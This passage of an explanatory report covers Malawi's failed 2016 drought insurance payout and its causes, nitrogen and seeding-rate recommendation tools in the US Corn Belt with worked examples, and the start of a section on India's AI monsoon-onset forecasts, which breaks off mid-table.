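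The insurer and the officials visited three districts in April and May. The insurer also hired a researcher from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September. On 14 November, African Risk Capacity (2016) announced that farmers had switched to maize that matured faster than the model assumed, and that the corrected model triggered a payout under an amended policy.

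| | African Risk Capacity | Reeves | e-Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | no figure | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
| First estimate of people affected | "a low number" | 20,594 | about 20,000 |
| Maize in the model | 120–140 days | 120–140 days | 120–140 days |
| Maize that many farmers grew | 90 days | 90 days, 60% of planting | 90–100 days |
| Revised estimate of people affected | no figure | 2 million | no figure |
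| Payout | about $8.1 million | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |
| Date of payment | after approval of a spending plan | January 2017 | January 2017 |

The insurer and its critic agree on the payout and the type of maize, but the insurer's public statements do not include the two estimates of people affected. Readers can still check the revised estimate against the payout. By the formula above, a payout of $8.1 million implies a modelled cost of $88.6 million, or 2.1 million people at $42 each. If the model had matched the official count of 6.5 million, the policy would have paid its maximum of $30 million.

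### The same dry weeks for two kinds of maize

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of maize variety changes the index. Farmers plant two varieties on 1 December. One matures in 90 days and the other in 130. Each needs more water per day as it grows, until it starts to ripen.

| Stage | Water needed per day | 90-day maize | 130-day maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | 2 mm | days 1–20 | days 1–25 |
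| Rapid growth | 4 mm | days 21–40 | days 26–65 |
| Flowering and grain filling | 6 mm | days 41–70 | days 66–105 |
| Ripening | 3 mm | days 71–90 | days 106–130 |
| Whole season | | 360 mm | 525 mm |

No rain falls for three weeks, from 12 January to 1 February (days 43 to 63). The soil holds 50 mm of water when the dry spell begins, and rain meets the crop's needs on all other days.

The 90-day maize is flowering and filling its grain throughout the dry spell, so it needs 21 × 6 = 126 mm of water. The soil supplies 50 mm, which leaves a shortage of 76 mm and an index of 79. The 130-day maize is still putting on leaves and needs only 84 mm, so it is 34 mm short and its index is 94. If an index below 90 counts as a drought, the model shows the district in drought only for the 90-day maize.

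Late rain makes the difference larger. A wet March helps the 130-day maize, which is still filling its grain, but not the 90-day maize, which is ripe by the end of February. The model counted rain that came too late for the maize in many fields, which probably explains much of the drop in its estimate after the late rains of 2016.

Fast maize can be the better choice in a drought. If the three dry weeks run from 4 to 24 February instead, the 90-day maize has nearly finished growing and scores 92, while the 130-day maize is flowering and scores 86. Reeves argues that the spread of fast-ripening hybrids made the 2016 drought much worse. That may be true, but it depends on when the rain stopped.

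The switch in maize varieties was a relationship shift, because the same rainfall now led to a different harvest. A check for unusual weather would not have caught it. A test against earlier droughts would also have missed it, because farmers grew slower-maturing maize in those years. In an interim analysis that Reeves cites, the insurer suggested that the error may have come from fitting the model mainly to past droughts instead of to current farming.

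### Why farmers had switched

There is little evidence that farmers switched to faster-maturing maize to adapt to climate change. The national survey found that farmers in every region had increasingly planted short-season varieties over the previous four seasons, so the trend began well before anyone forecast the El Niño of 2015–16.

Government policy and higher yields are at least as likely to have caused the switch to faster-maturing maize. Malawi had subsidised hybrid seed since 2005–06, and aid projects promoted it. Women farmers in two districts told ActionAid that they preferred hybrids when the rains were good, because they yield more, but that local varieties had withstood drought better. If other farmers thought the same, many chose the faster maize despite the drought risk.

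Climate did play a part in the last of those seasons. According to e-Pact, the government expected an El Niño, advised farmers to plant short-season maize and gave free hybrid seed to about 1.8 million people. But that January, the famine early-warning service FEWS NET (2016) reported that nearly 40% of farmers had not received their subsidised seed and fertiliser by the middle of the season, and that these farmers had planted seed saved from earlier harvests. Because the advice was a response to one seasonal forecast, it can explain only part of a change that had been under way for years.

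The advice also meant that one part of the government was encouraging farmers to grow 90-day maize while its insurance policy assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature. The agriculture ministry's seed programme therefore had some of the information the insurance model needed, but not the exact share of farmers who had switched.

### Other errors in the model

The wrong maize was probably only part of the explanation. According to e-Pact, the survey report, which the insurer did not publish, recorded low yields for both fast and slow varieties. The evaluators also describe the model's crop as an average of three common types of maize, which would make the mismatch smaller than one between a slow variety and a fast one. They concluded that the variety was a significant cause but could not confirm that it fully explained the failure. An earlier analysis by the insurer had found that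 changing the maize type raised the number of people affected, but not enough to trigger a payout.

Heat is another likely cause. The model did not use the season's actual temperatures, so it left out the extra water that crops and soil lose on hot days. In the survey, 53% of farmers said high temperatures had made the dry spells worse, and 47% said heat had damaged their crops directly. The model also treated a water shortage at flowering as no worse than an equal shortage at another stage.

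The model's baseline for drought was also a problem. Reeves reports that the model compared each district's index with the median of only the previous five seasons, most of which had been drier than the long-term average. For example, a district's last five values might be 70, 75, 72, 90 and 74, and the five before that 92, 88, 95, 90 and 91. A new value of 73 would be almost normal against the five-year median of 74, but 18% below the ten-year median of 89. A run of dry years lowers a short baseline, which makes the next drought look normal. In 2016 the model classified only two districts as abnormally dry.

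The rainfall data are also disputed. The insurer found that the satellite estimates were in line with Malawi's rain gauges, but Malawian specialists told the evaluators that the correlation was only 60% and that they would not have recommended buying the policy yet. Other officials said these specialists were trying to avoid blame because they had helped set up the model.

The insurer told Malawian officials that the model's inaccuracies usually cancel out, but that in 2016 they all pushed in the same direction. This was partly to be expected, because drought years in Malawi are often hot as well, and a model that leaves out heat will tend to underestimate losses in the years when the government needs the money.

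### The critics and the insurer's reply

Much of Reeves's criticism concerns the late payment. Malawi had planned for a payout in May 2016, so that it could begin distributing food by August. By January 2017 the government had already had to look for money elsewhere, and $3.1 million of the payout went to refill the grain reserve. The whole payout was about 2% of the estimated cost of the response.

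Reeves also argues that insurance is a poor way to pay for droughts as frequent as Malawi's. The policy covered a drought expected once in five years. Clarke and Hill, in a cost-benefit study requested by African Risk Capacity, found that giving governments the premium money directly is better if payouts come more often than once in six years. The study assumed that each dollar of payout costs $1.50 to deliver, and a later analysis put the cost at $2.

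In its reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity blamed outdated farming information and said the model had worked as designed. It argued that governments with large deficits can't save for droughts, and that pooling the risk across countries roughly halves the cost of cover. It also pointed to its first year, when Senegal, Niger and Mauritania paid $8 million in premiums and received $26.3 million.

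Those three countries are a favourable sample. Kenya paid $18 million over two years and received nothing. Members paid about $55 million over the first four years, according to e-Pact, while the insurer reported payouts of $34 million in its first three. Insurance normally costs more than it pays out, so these figures don't prove that the cover was worthless, but they make speed and accuracy more important, because a government buys the policy to have cash when it needs it.

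The correction was controversial. The contract had no procedure for reviewing a result that looked wrong. In September the finance minister said the insurer had agreed to pay about $4 million, slightly less than the premium, according to The Nation's report *Malawi to get K3 billion from insurer*. To Reeves, the change from $4 million to $8.1 million suggested bargaining. The insurer denied any negotiation and said its members, including the British and German funders, had unanimously approved the change to the policy. By May 2017 it had not published a detailed recalculation that outsiders could check.

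Index insurance is meant to pay without an inspection, so correcting the index by field survey removes part of the reason for using it. Malawi's survey took months. Such corrections may also favour governments, which will ask for a survey when they receive too little but have no reason to when they receive too much. An insurer that corrects only its underpayments will pay more on average than its index predicts, and will have to raise premiums to cover the difference. ActionAid recommended a separate reserve for cases in which the model clearly misses a drought.

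### Changes to the model and later droughts

After 2016 the insurer changed Malawi's reference crop and added checks on the information governments supply. According to e-Pact, its technical staff also decided that the model should account for temperature and the timing of dry spells, but this was still a plan in 2017. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17.

Malawi later rejoined the insurance scheme, and in 2022 it received $14.2 million after its driest season since 1981, as Insurance Insider ILS reported in *African Risk Capacity to pay out $14.2mn in Malawi drought cover*.

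The next major test was the El Niño drought of 2023–24. Africa RiskView estimated that the drought had affected 4.7 million Malawians, and the policy triggered in April 2024, according to Africa Science News' *UNHCR provides critical assistance to Malawi nationals and refugees amid crippling drought*. The government received $11.2 million, and the UN refugee agency received $400,000 under its own policy.

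| Season | Model's estimate of people affected | Official count of people short of food | Payout to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16, original model | 20,594 | 6.5 million | none |
| 2015–16, corrected model | 2 million | 6.5 million | $8.1 million |
| 2023–24 | 4.7 million | 4.2 million, expected to reach 5.7 million | $11.2 million |

The official figure of 4.2 million for May to September 2024 comes from Humanitarian Action's *Drought Flash Appeal July 2024* (2024), and CGTN (2024) reported the expected rise to 5.7 million by October. The model's estimate was far closer to the official figure than in 2016, but the two columns measure different things. The model is meant to count only people affected by drought, while the official assessments count everyone short of food, including those hit by high prices or earlier disasters.

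The 2024 drought was also an easier test. A record dry spell of more than 50 days affected large parts of southern Africa, including Malawi, according to ReliefWeb's *Food Security Early Warning System* (2024). In the invented calendar, 50 dry days from 12 January reduce the index to 51 for the 90-day maize and 61 for the 130-day maize. The model would have signalled a severe drought with either crop, so the result is weak evidence that it now assumes the right maize. A season of short dry spells, like 2015–16, would be a better test.

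Mismatches between the model and actual losses still occur in the countries the insurer covers. In *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024) examined 16 drought payouts made between 2020 and 2023. The median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding the countries where such mismatches had occurred. Only two payouts came within 30 days of the end of the season. The evaluators also found significant concerns about the model's performance.

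According to Capacity4dev, the model estimated for 2024–25 that drought could affect up to 9 million people in Malawi, more than 40% of the population. This is an upper estimate and is not comparable with an end-of-season count. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, from the Feinstein International Center, describes a policy that African Risk Capacity has designed for Malawi and Zambia, which pays when forecasts predict a drought. Such a policy could deliver money before the harvest fails, but its basis risk also includes errors in the weather forecast.

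## Nitrogen and planting density in the US Corn Belt: yield as the target

Malawi's insurer could fix part of its problem by using the right maize variety in its model. With nitrogen and planting tools in the US Corn Belt, people also disagree about what the tools should aim for. Many use yield as their proxy objective, but farmers also want profit and protection from bad years, and towns downstream want clean water. The nitrogen rate that maximizes yield is higher than the one that maximizes profit, and counting pollution as a cost lowers the best rate further. All three rates depend on future rainfall.

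### How a tool arrives at a nitrogen rate

The oldest method starts from the yield the farmer expects. Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states*, trace it to the early 1970s. In pounds per acre, the general formula is

nitrogen rate = 1.2 × expected yield − credit for the previous crop

A farmer who expects 180 bushels after soybeans and subtracts a typical credit of 40 pounds would apply 176 pounds. Nebraska's version also subtracts the nitrate already in the soil and the nitrogen that organic matter will release. Most universities in the region dropped yield goals in the 1990s and early 2000s because expected yield had predicted a field's nitrogen needs poorly. Ohio kept a factor of 1.21 pounds per bushel until 2005, according to Ohio State University Extension. Many farmers still use the rule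 because it is simple.

Several states replaced it with a method called Maximum Return to Nitrogen, which farmers can use through a free website, the Corn Nitrogen Rate Calculator. Researchers apply different rates to plots in the same field and fit a curve yᵢ(N) to the yields in each trial i. The calculator then finds the one rate N that gives the highest average profit across all n trials:

average profit = (1/n) Σ [p · yᵢ(N) − c · N]

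Here p is the price of corn and c is the price of nitrogen. The result is a good long-run rate for that region, and it does not change with this year's weather.

Maize-N, Adapt-N and the commercial product FieldView Pro instead use process-based crop models, which simulate nitrogen in the soil and crop from the field's soil data, planting date and weather so far. Maize-N uses weather from past years for the rest of the season, so its advice can account for a wet April but not for a wet June that hasn't happened yet.

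Other tools measure the field directly. With Iowa's late-spring nitrate test, the recommended rate is 8 pounds of nitrogen per acre for every part per million by which soil nitrate falls short of 25, so a reading of 15 means 80 pounds. Sensors on a tractor can also estimate from leaf colour whether the crop is short of nitrogen.

### Yield, profit and pollution on one curve

An invented curve shows how the targets differ. If N is pounds of nitrogen per acre, then

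yield = 80 + N − 0.0025N²

The first pound of nitrogen adds almost a full bushel, and each further pound adds slightly less. The gain from one more pound is 1 − 0.005N bushels, which reaches zero at 200 pounds. That rate, which agronomists call the agronomic optimum, gives the highest yield, 180 bushels.

Suppose a pound of nitrogen costs a tenth of the price of a bushel. The last pound is worth buying only if it adds at least 0.1 bushels, so profit peaks where 1 − 0.005N = 0.1. This gives an economic optimum nitrogen rate of 180 pounds, with a yield of 179 bushels. Adding a pollution charge of a tenth of a bushel's price per pound lowers the optimum to 160 pounds, with a yield of 176 bushels. Doubling the fertiliser price would have the same effect.

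| Nitrogen (pounds per acre) | Yield (bushels) | Yield minus fertiliser cost | Minus pollution charge as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 171 | 157 | 143 |
| 160 | 176 | 160 | 144 |
| 180 | 179 | 161 | 143 |
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 140 |

Near its peak, profit hardly changes with the nitrogen rate. A farmer who aims for maximum yield applies 20 pounds too much and loses the value of one bushel out of 161, far too little to notice in a real field. A larger share of the extra nitrogen ends up in the river, because the crop gains almost nothing from it.

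### Why uncertain rain raises the rate

Real yields usually level off at their maximum instead of falling, so suppose that yield stays at 180 bushels once the crop has all the nitrogen it can use. Suppose also that every other spring is wet and that the rain then washes 60 pounds of nitrogen out of the soil. The economic optimum is 180 pounds after a normal spring and 240 after a wet one.

A farmer who applies 180 pounds of nitrogen, the right rate for a normal spring, loses profit worth 9 bushels if the spring is wet, while one who applies 240 pounds, the right rate for a wet spring, loses only 5 if it is normal. Because too little nitrogen costs more than too much, average profit is highest at 220 pounds, 10 more than the average of the two rates.

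| Target | Nitrogen rate | Average yield | Average profit in bushels | Profit after a wet spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yield | 260 | 180.0 | 154.0 | 154.0 |
| Best result in the worse year | 240 | 179.5 | 155.5 | 155.0 |
| Highest average profit | 220 | 178.0 | 156.0 | 154.0 |
| Highest average profit after the pollution charge | 190 | 173.8 | 154.8 | 148.8 |

The profit column leaves out the pollution charge, so it shows what the farmer earns if nobody collects the charge. The rates differ by 70 pounds, but average profit differs by only 2 bushels. A cautious farmer will choose about 240 pounds, because the low rate that is better for the river costs the farmer most in wet springs.

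Farmers do apply more nitrogen than the recommended rate so that they don't miss the full yield in a good year. *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* (Palmero, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes this extra nitrogen as insurance. The pooled-trial method already includes some of this insurance because it maximises average profit across wet and dry trials. If the two springs above were its only trials, it would recommend 220 pounds.

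### A test of 31 tools

Ransom and colleagues compared the public tools at 49 sites in eight states from 2014 to 2016. At each site, they applied nitrogen at eight rates, from 0 to about 280 pounds per acre. In some plots they applied it all at planting, and in others they applied 40 pounds at planting and the rest when the corn had nine leaves. They calculated each site's economic optimum from the harvests, using prices of $4 a bushel for corn and 40 cents a pound for nitrogen, the same ratio as in the invented example. They counted a tool used at both times as two tools, for a total of 31.

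The optimum nitrogen rate ranged from zero to the highest rate in the trial. Only ten of the 31 tools recommended higher rates where the crop needed more nitrogen, and the best of them, the late-spring nitrate test, explained 20% of the variation in the optimum. Most yield-goal formulas tended to recommend more nitrogen where the crop needed less.

| Method | When the farmer applies most of the nitrogen | Average error (pounds per acre) | Typical error (RMSE) | Sites within 27 pounds of the optimum |
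|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's usual rate | Planting | +21 | 79 | 31% |
| General yield goal | Planting | +52 | 104 | 14% |
| Pooled trials | Planting | +14 | 69 | 39% |
| Maize-N simulation | Planting | −62 | 112 | 18% |
| One rate for all sites (151 pounds) | Planting | 0 | 74 | |
| General soil nitrate test | Nine leaves | −4 | 62 | 43% |
| Leaf-colour sensor | Nine leaves | −6 | 74 | 44% |
| One rate for all sites (142 pounds) | Nine leaves | 0 | 62 | |

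The two "one rate" rows show the error from giving every field the average optimum, which equals the standard deviation of the optimum across sites. This is a simple baseline, like climatology in weather forecasting. Only three tools clearly beat it at planting, and none did for the later application. The comparison puts the tools at a slight disadvantage, because nobody knew the average beforehand. It also makes the pooled-trial method look better than it should, because the researchers could test that method at only 36 sites. Missouri and Nebraska had no suitable database.

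The pooled-trial method's recommendations exceed the optimum by 14 pounds on average, which may not be a fault. A method that maximises average profit should recommend somewhat more than the average optimum, as the example of wet and normal springs shows.

Maize-N failed in a different way. Its developers built it for the western Corn Belt, and several of its fixed parameters may not suit soils further east. Using the season's actual weather up to the nine-leaf stage did not reliably improve its recommendations, and at 23 of the 49 sites the later recommendation was further off than the earlier one. The researchers did not test Adapt-N or FieldView Pro, so the result is not direct evidence about either tool.

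Compared with the perfect rate, most tools cost the farmer between $20 and $62 an acre, including soil tests and extra passes over the field. Maize-N cost $109. The differences among the other tools were mostly too small to be statistically reliable. Pollution costs differed more clearly, from a saving of $22 an acre to an extra cost of $75, and were highest for yield-goal formulas. A farmer who compares tools by profit alone therefore has little reason to give up a yield goal.

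### How much of the error comes from later weather

Ransom and colleagues did not separate the weather after application from other causes, so their test does not show what percentage was due to that weather, but they did find that weather had a dominating effect. Sites within a state often had similar soils and management, yet of the ten tools that tracked the optimum, six did so in only one of the three years.

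Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect for only part of the season, up to the nine-leaf stage. When farmers waited until that stage to apply most of the nitrogen, the variance of the optimum was about 29% lower than with a single application at planting. Much of that reduction probably reflects nitrogen that spring rain would otherwise have washed away.

Newer trials in Iowa point to a similar share for differences between years. Iowa Corn Growers Association's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026) gives these averages from the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, a programme of trials on working farms:

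| Year | Economic optimum (pounds per acre) | Yield (bushels) | Pounds per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 196 ± 35 | 228 ± 30 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 226 ± 40 | 243 ± 33 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 171 ± 40 | 228 ± 27 | 0.75 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, about a quarter of the variance in the optimum is between years and the rest is between farms in the same year. Rainfall differed between farms, so weather could account for more than a quarter. But some of the difference between years may come from nitrate left in the soil before planting, which a farmer could have measured.

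The average yield was the same in 2023 and 2025, but the optimal nitrogen rate was 25 pounds lower in 2025, so no formula based on yield alone can give the right rate for both years. With the invented curve, a farmer who applied the 2025 optimum in a year like 2024 would be 55 pounds short and lose about 7.6 bushels.

A small part of the tools' measured error comes from uncertainty in the optimum they are compared against. Even after harvest, Palmero and colleagues' 95% interval for a site's economically optimal nitrogen rate averaged 72 pounds wide. That implies a standard error of roughly 18 pounds, which would account for about 7% of the pooled-trial method's mean squared error at planting.

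Machine learning has not yet removed much of the rest. *Combining Corn N Recommendation Tools* (Ransom, 2023) used it to combine several tools on data from the same 49 sites, and described the gains from earlier attempts to improve such tools as modest.

### Optimum rates have been rising

In 2025, Mitchell Baum and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that the economically optimal nitrogen rate in the Corn Belt rose by about 1.2% a year from 1991 to 2021. They attributed this mainly to wetter springs, which wash away more nitrogen, and to higher yields, which remove more of it from the field. The trend surprised the researchers but matched what Iowa farmers had reported in surveys about their own rates, according to Roepke (2025), in *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades*.

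For a tool based on past trials, the part of the rise due to new varieties and higher yields is a relationship shift. A calculator that gives equal weight to the last ten years of trials is about five years behind on average. If the best rate rises 1.2% a year, the calculator's rate would be about 6% too low, or 10 pounds on a rate of 170. *Updated Corn Nitrogen Rates* (Kaiser and Fernandez, 2025) reports that the University of Minnesota's suggested rates rose by about 10 pounds when it added trials from 2022 to 2024 to its database, but three years of unusual weather could also have caused that increase.

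Higher yields do not always need proportionately more fertiliser. Thirty years ago, Iowa State recommended 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel, while farmers now commonly aim for 0.7 or less. Researchers analysed 431 Ohio trials from 1976 to 2021 and found that yields had also risen on plots without nitrogen fertiliser, though summaries of the study disagree about how much. Science Societies reports that the annual gain without fertiliser was 80% of the gain with it. Ohio State University's *Nitrogen rate to optimize corn yield* gives gains of 1.2 bushels a year with fertiliser and 0.5 without, or about 42%. By either figure, better varieties and soil management account for a good part of the rise.

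The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative tries to keep its advice current by running new trials every year, and it reports more than 1,400 since 2022. Its online tool N-FACT, released in early 2025, combines the trial results with crop simulations. The user enters a location, planting date, soil nitrogen, crop rotation and prices, and chooses what weather to expect. N-FACT therefore shows how much the nitrogen rate depends on rain, but the farmer has to guess how much rain will fall. About 8,000 people used it in 2025. The average optimum rates for 2023 to 2025 were measured after harvest, so they don't show how close N-FACT's advice came to them.

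### Planting density and drought

Farmers have also raised yields by planting corn more densely. Higher density accounted for 16% of the yield gain in Iowa from 1929 to 1962 and 21% in Minnesota from 1930 to 1970, according to earlier studies cited in *Analysis of Long Term Study Indicates Both Agronomic Optimal Plant Density*. More plants catch more sunlight, but each has less soil to draw water from.

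An invented example shows how a seed rate tuned to good years can cost more in a dry one. Let D be thousands of plants per acre:

good year: yield = 220 − 0.25(D − 36)²

dry year: yield = 110 − 0.25(D − 26)²

| Plants per acre | Good year | Dry year | Loss from drought | Average, 1 dry year in 10 | Average, 4 dry years in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 211 | 106 | 105 | 200.5 | 169 |
| 36,000 | 220 | 85 | 135 | 206.5 | 166 |

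Planting the denser crop gains 9 bushels per acre in a good year and loses 21 in a dry one, so it raises average yield as long as fewer than three years in ten are dry. Once the cost of the extra seed is counted, dry years must be rarer still for it to be profitable. Software that sets seed rates from a few good years of yield maps will recommend 36,000 plants per acre, and that will usually be the better choice. But the denser crop also widens the gap between good and dry years by 30 bushels per acre, and if more than three years in ten become dry, it lowers average yield too.

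In *Greater sensitivity to drought accompanies maize yield increase in the US Midwest*, Lobell, Roberts and colleagues (2014) analysed field-level records from 1995 to 2012. They found that corn yields rose in both good and bad conditions, but dry air reduced yields more towards the end of the period. They linked this greater sensitivity to denser planting, which had outweighed the benefits of better varieties and more carbon dioxide.

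*Changes in the drought sensitivity of US maize yields* (2020) tested the result in two ways. The first test, which compared dry years with wet ones, was inconclusive because severe droughts are too rare. The 2014 result calls for some caution for the same reason, since its records cover only 18 years and end with the exceptional drought of 2012. The second test compared places within the same county whose soils hold different amounts of water. The yield advantage of soils that hold more water had grown by 55% on average since 1999, and by more in drier states. This is good evidence that lack of water now reduces yields by more bushels than it used to, but it does not show that density is the cause.

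Breeding trials seem to show the opposite. Zhao, Tack and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent improvements in maize yield and drought resistance through breeding advances*, analysed 92,096 yields from university trials in five states between 2000 and 2020. Newer hybrids lost less yield to dry air during grain filling, and hybrids sold as drought-tolerant were about 30% more resistant than others at that stage. Zhao and colleagues argue that farm and county records cannot show this because they do not identify the hybrids.

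Both findings can be true because the trials compare hybrids under near-ideal management, while farm records also reflect planting density and soil. Farmers may plant a tougher hybrid more densely, which raises the average yield but loses some of the protection. The trial data are also consistent with a growing loss in bushels. Yields rose by 0.17 tonnes per hectare a year in the best conditions and 0.13 in the worst. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, it adds up to about 13 bushels an acre over 20 years.

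The size of the breeding gain is less certain than its direction. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the drier air from 1 °C of warming would cut yields of old hybrids by 25% and of new ones by 16%. They also project that old hybrids would lose only about 8% by 2100 under a moderate emissions scenario, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% estimate.

Planting density may have stopped rising. *Commercial Maize Seeding Rates Look to Have Hit a Ceiling* (Zhao and Lindsey, 2025) describes the same trade-off between the number of plants and the yield of each one. If seeding rates have levelled off, newer hybrids could begin to reduce the losses on farms too.

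### The case for yield, and the alternatives

Yield is a practical target because combines already map it, whereas nobody measures how much nitrate leaves each field. It also closely tracks what the farmer earns. On the invented curve, aiming for maximum yield reduces profit by less than 1%, and Baum and colleagues found that the gap between the agronomic and economic optimum shrank by 79% in 30 years.

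Yield also matters because it affects how much land farmers need. If yields fall by 6%, the same harvest takes about 6.4% more land, and that land loses nitrogen too. The size of this effect depends on how much nitrogen is cut. On the invented curve, cutting nitrogen from 200 to 160 pounds lowers the yield from 180 to 176 bushels. Replacing the lost grain takes 2.3% more land, but total nitrogen use still falls by 18%.

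Profit is the easiest alternative target to adopt, since the pooled-trial calculator already uses it. Switching to it may not change the recommended nitrogen rate much. Palmero and colleagues estimate that the rates that maximize yield and profit are about 16 pounds per acre apart, but they cite an earlier estimate of only about 3. A small gap also means that yield falls steeply just below the profit-maximizing rate. If the gap in the invented example were 3 pounds instead of 20, cutting another 20 pounds would cost the farmer 6.7 bushels instead of one.

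This steepness is behind much of the disagreement about how far farmers can cut nitrogen. Palmero and colleagues conclude that cutting it to 12–16% below the yield-maximising rate would lower yield by only about 0.5–1.4% and reduce nitrate leaching by 9–17%. They used the same 49 trials as Ransom and colleagues but dropped 17 because the fit was poor or the yield was still rising at the highest rate. The dropped trials include the fields where a cut is most likely to reduce yield, so the low risk applies to fields with a clear optimum. Baum and colleagues found that lowering the rate to account for environmental costs would reduce yields by about 6% and nitrogen losses only slightly.

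The old promise was that lower nitrogen rates would save farmers money and clean up rivers. Prairie Rivers of Iowa's *The economics of nitrogen have changed. Has our thinking?* now calls this too good to be true for most farmers. But in 27 trials with Practical Farmers of Iowa, farmers cut their usual rates by 10% to 62%, and 19 of the trials potentially saved money, according to NCAT's *Farmer Nitrogen-Reduction Experiments Yield Results* (2026). These farmers are not typical, because they all routinely grew cover crops and chose how much to cut.

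A farmer who sets the target by downside risk, mainly to avoid a bad year, applies more nitrogen (240 pounds instead of 220 in the example) but plants fewer seeds. Iowa State University Extension's *Late Spring Nitrate Test* makes the risk of running short explicit. The farmer enters how many bushels they are willing to lose, and the tool gives the probability that more nitrogen would raise the yield. It is based on only 62 trials, all from 2023 to 2025. Palmero and colleagues also mention nitrogen insurance, which would pay farmers who lose yield after cutting their rate, so they wouldn't need to apply extra nitrogen as protection.

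Nitrogen loss is the most direct target for a tool meant to keep water clean, but the tool has to estimate the loss and then put a price on it. Ransom and colleagues used $2.75 per kilogram of nitrate nitrogen, the cost of preventing the loss. Palmero and colleagues used $18.54 per kilogram leached. At these prices, two tools with identical crop predictions could still recommend quite different nitrogen rates. Evaluators can also check whether a tool changed any decisions, as in the work on India's monsoon forecasts, but a changed nitrogen rate is useful only if it is better than the old one.

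### Nitrate in central Iowa's drinking water

In 2025, Central Iowa Water Works, which supplies 600,000 people in and around Des Moines, banned lawn watering because it could not remove nitrate fast enough to meet full summer demand. The ban lasted from 12 June to 7 August, according to Little Village. US rules allow up to 10 milligrams of nitrate per litre of drinking water, a limit meant to protect infants from a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood.

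Hanson (2025), in *Water use drops, but ban on lawn watering remains for central Iowans*, reports that nitrate in the region's two main rivers was at its highest since 2013 and that the head of Des Moines Water Works named fertiliser as the main source. The order of the weather also mattered, because nitrate builds up in fields during drought and washes out when the rain returns. Iowa Public Radio (2025) reports that this happened in 2024, when spring rain ended a four-year drought. A nitrogen rate that suits an average year can therefore leave a surplus in a dry year that washes into the river in a later, wetter year.

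The episode is evidence of a cost that neither yield nor farm profit accounts for. The evidence does not show that a recommendation tool caused the episode, or that farmers had applied more nitrogen than the tools advised. Some nitrate is lost from fields even at the most profitable nitrogen rate.

Running the nitrate removal plant cost $1.6 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Des Moines metro taps backup water early amid nitrate concerns* (2026). That is less than $3 per customer, but it excludes construction, the effects of the watering ban and any harm further downstream. Central Iowa Water Works (2026) announced in July that the plant had started again on 6 January 2026 and run for 193 days, beating the 2015 record of 177. At $11,000 to $16,000 a day, that comes to $2.1 million to $3.1 million. An official explained in Iowa Public Radio's *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering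 ban for 600,000 people* (2026) that the utility bases its nitrate removal budget on historical trends and had not budgeted enough for the last couple of years.

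## India's AI monsoon forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers the chances that lasting monsoon rain would start in their area in the coming weeks, to help them decide when to sow. The forecasts combined two AI weather models with more than a century of rain records, and they did well in a year when the monsoon stalled for over two weeks. In 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched its own AI-based system shortly before the driest June in more than a decade.

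### Why the start of lasting rain matters

The monsoon normally reaches Kerala, at the southern tip of India, around 1 June and spreads to most of the country by July. Farmers without irrigation wait for it before they sow. If they sow after the first good rain and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings die, and the farmers have to buy seed again or leave their fields empty. Waiting for more rain is safer, but it shortens the growing season and rules out some crops.

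How long to wait depends on the farmer. Suppose that sowing today earns 100 if the rain lasts and loses 60 if it stops, while waiting two weeks earns 70 either way. If p is the chance of a false start, sowing today is better on average when

100(1 − p) − 60p > 70

which means p must be below about 19%. A neighbour with a well can keep the seedlings alive and still earn 40 after a false start, so for the neighbour sowing is better up to 50%. If the chance is 30%, the first farmer should wait and the second should sow.

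A single instruction to both would be wrong for one of them. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends sending farmers probabilities. It shows mathematically that farmers do at least as well on average with calibrated probabilities, which match how often the events occur, as with a yes-or-no message based on those probabilities.

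For the forecasts, the researchers defined the start of lasting rain as the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place. The spell doesn't count if a ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days. They ignored rain before the monsoon's official arrival in Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon.

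Until 2025, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala several weeks ahead, but its advance across the rest of India only one to three days ahead. The Kerala date correlates little with the start of the rains elsewhere, so farmers outside Kerala had little advance notice of when their rains would begin.

### A test of seven weather models

Conventional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics, which takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past global weather instead. In simplified form, it calculates

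x(t + 6 hours) = N(x(t))

where x is the state of the atmosphere around the world and N is a neural network. Feeding each result back in gives the next six hours, so a 35-day forecast takes 140 steps. Developers train these models to keep the error small over the first few hours or days. None of the models in the Indian project had trained specifically to predict the monsoon.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested which of six AI models and one physics-based model could predict the monsoon's onset. The researchers started a forecast twice a week from early May of each year, as a weather service would. Many earlier tests had started forecasts shortly before a known onset, which gives a model little opportunity to raise a false alarm. The researchers compared the forecasts with rain-gauge data from ten squares,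 each about 400 km wide, in central India. They used the average onset date since 1901 as the baseline.

For 2019 to 2024, nearly all the models were more accurate than the average date up to 15 days ahead, most by about two days. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as the average date or worse, although a few stayed somewhat more accurate up to around three weeks ahead.

| Model | Type | Result or limitation in the test |
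|---|---|---|
| IFS (European weather centre) | Physics | Some skill to about three weeks |
| AIFS (European weather centre) | AI | Fast to run; chosen for 2025 |
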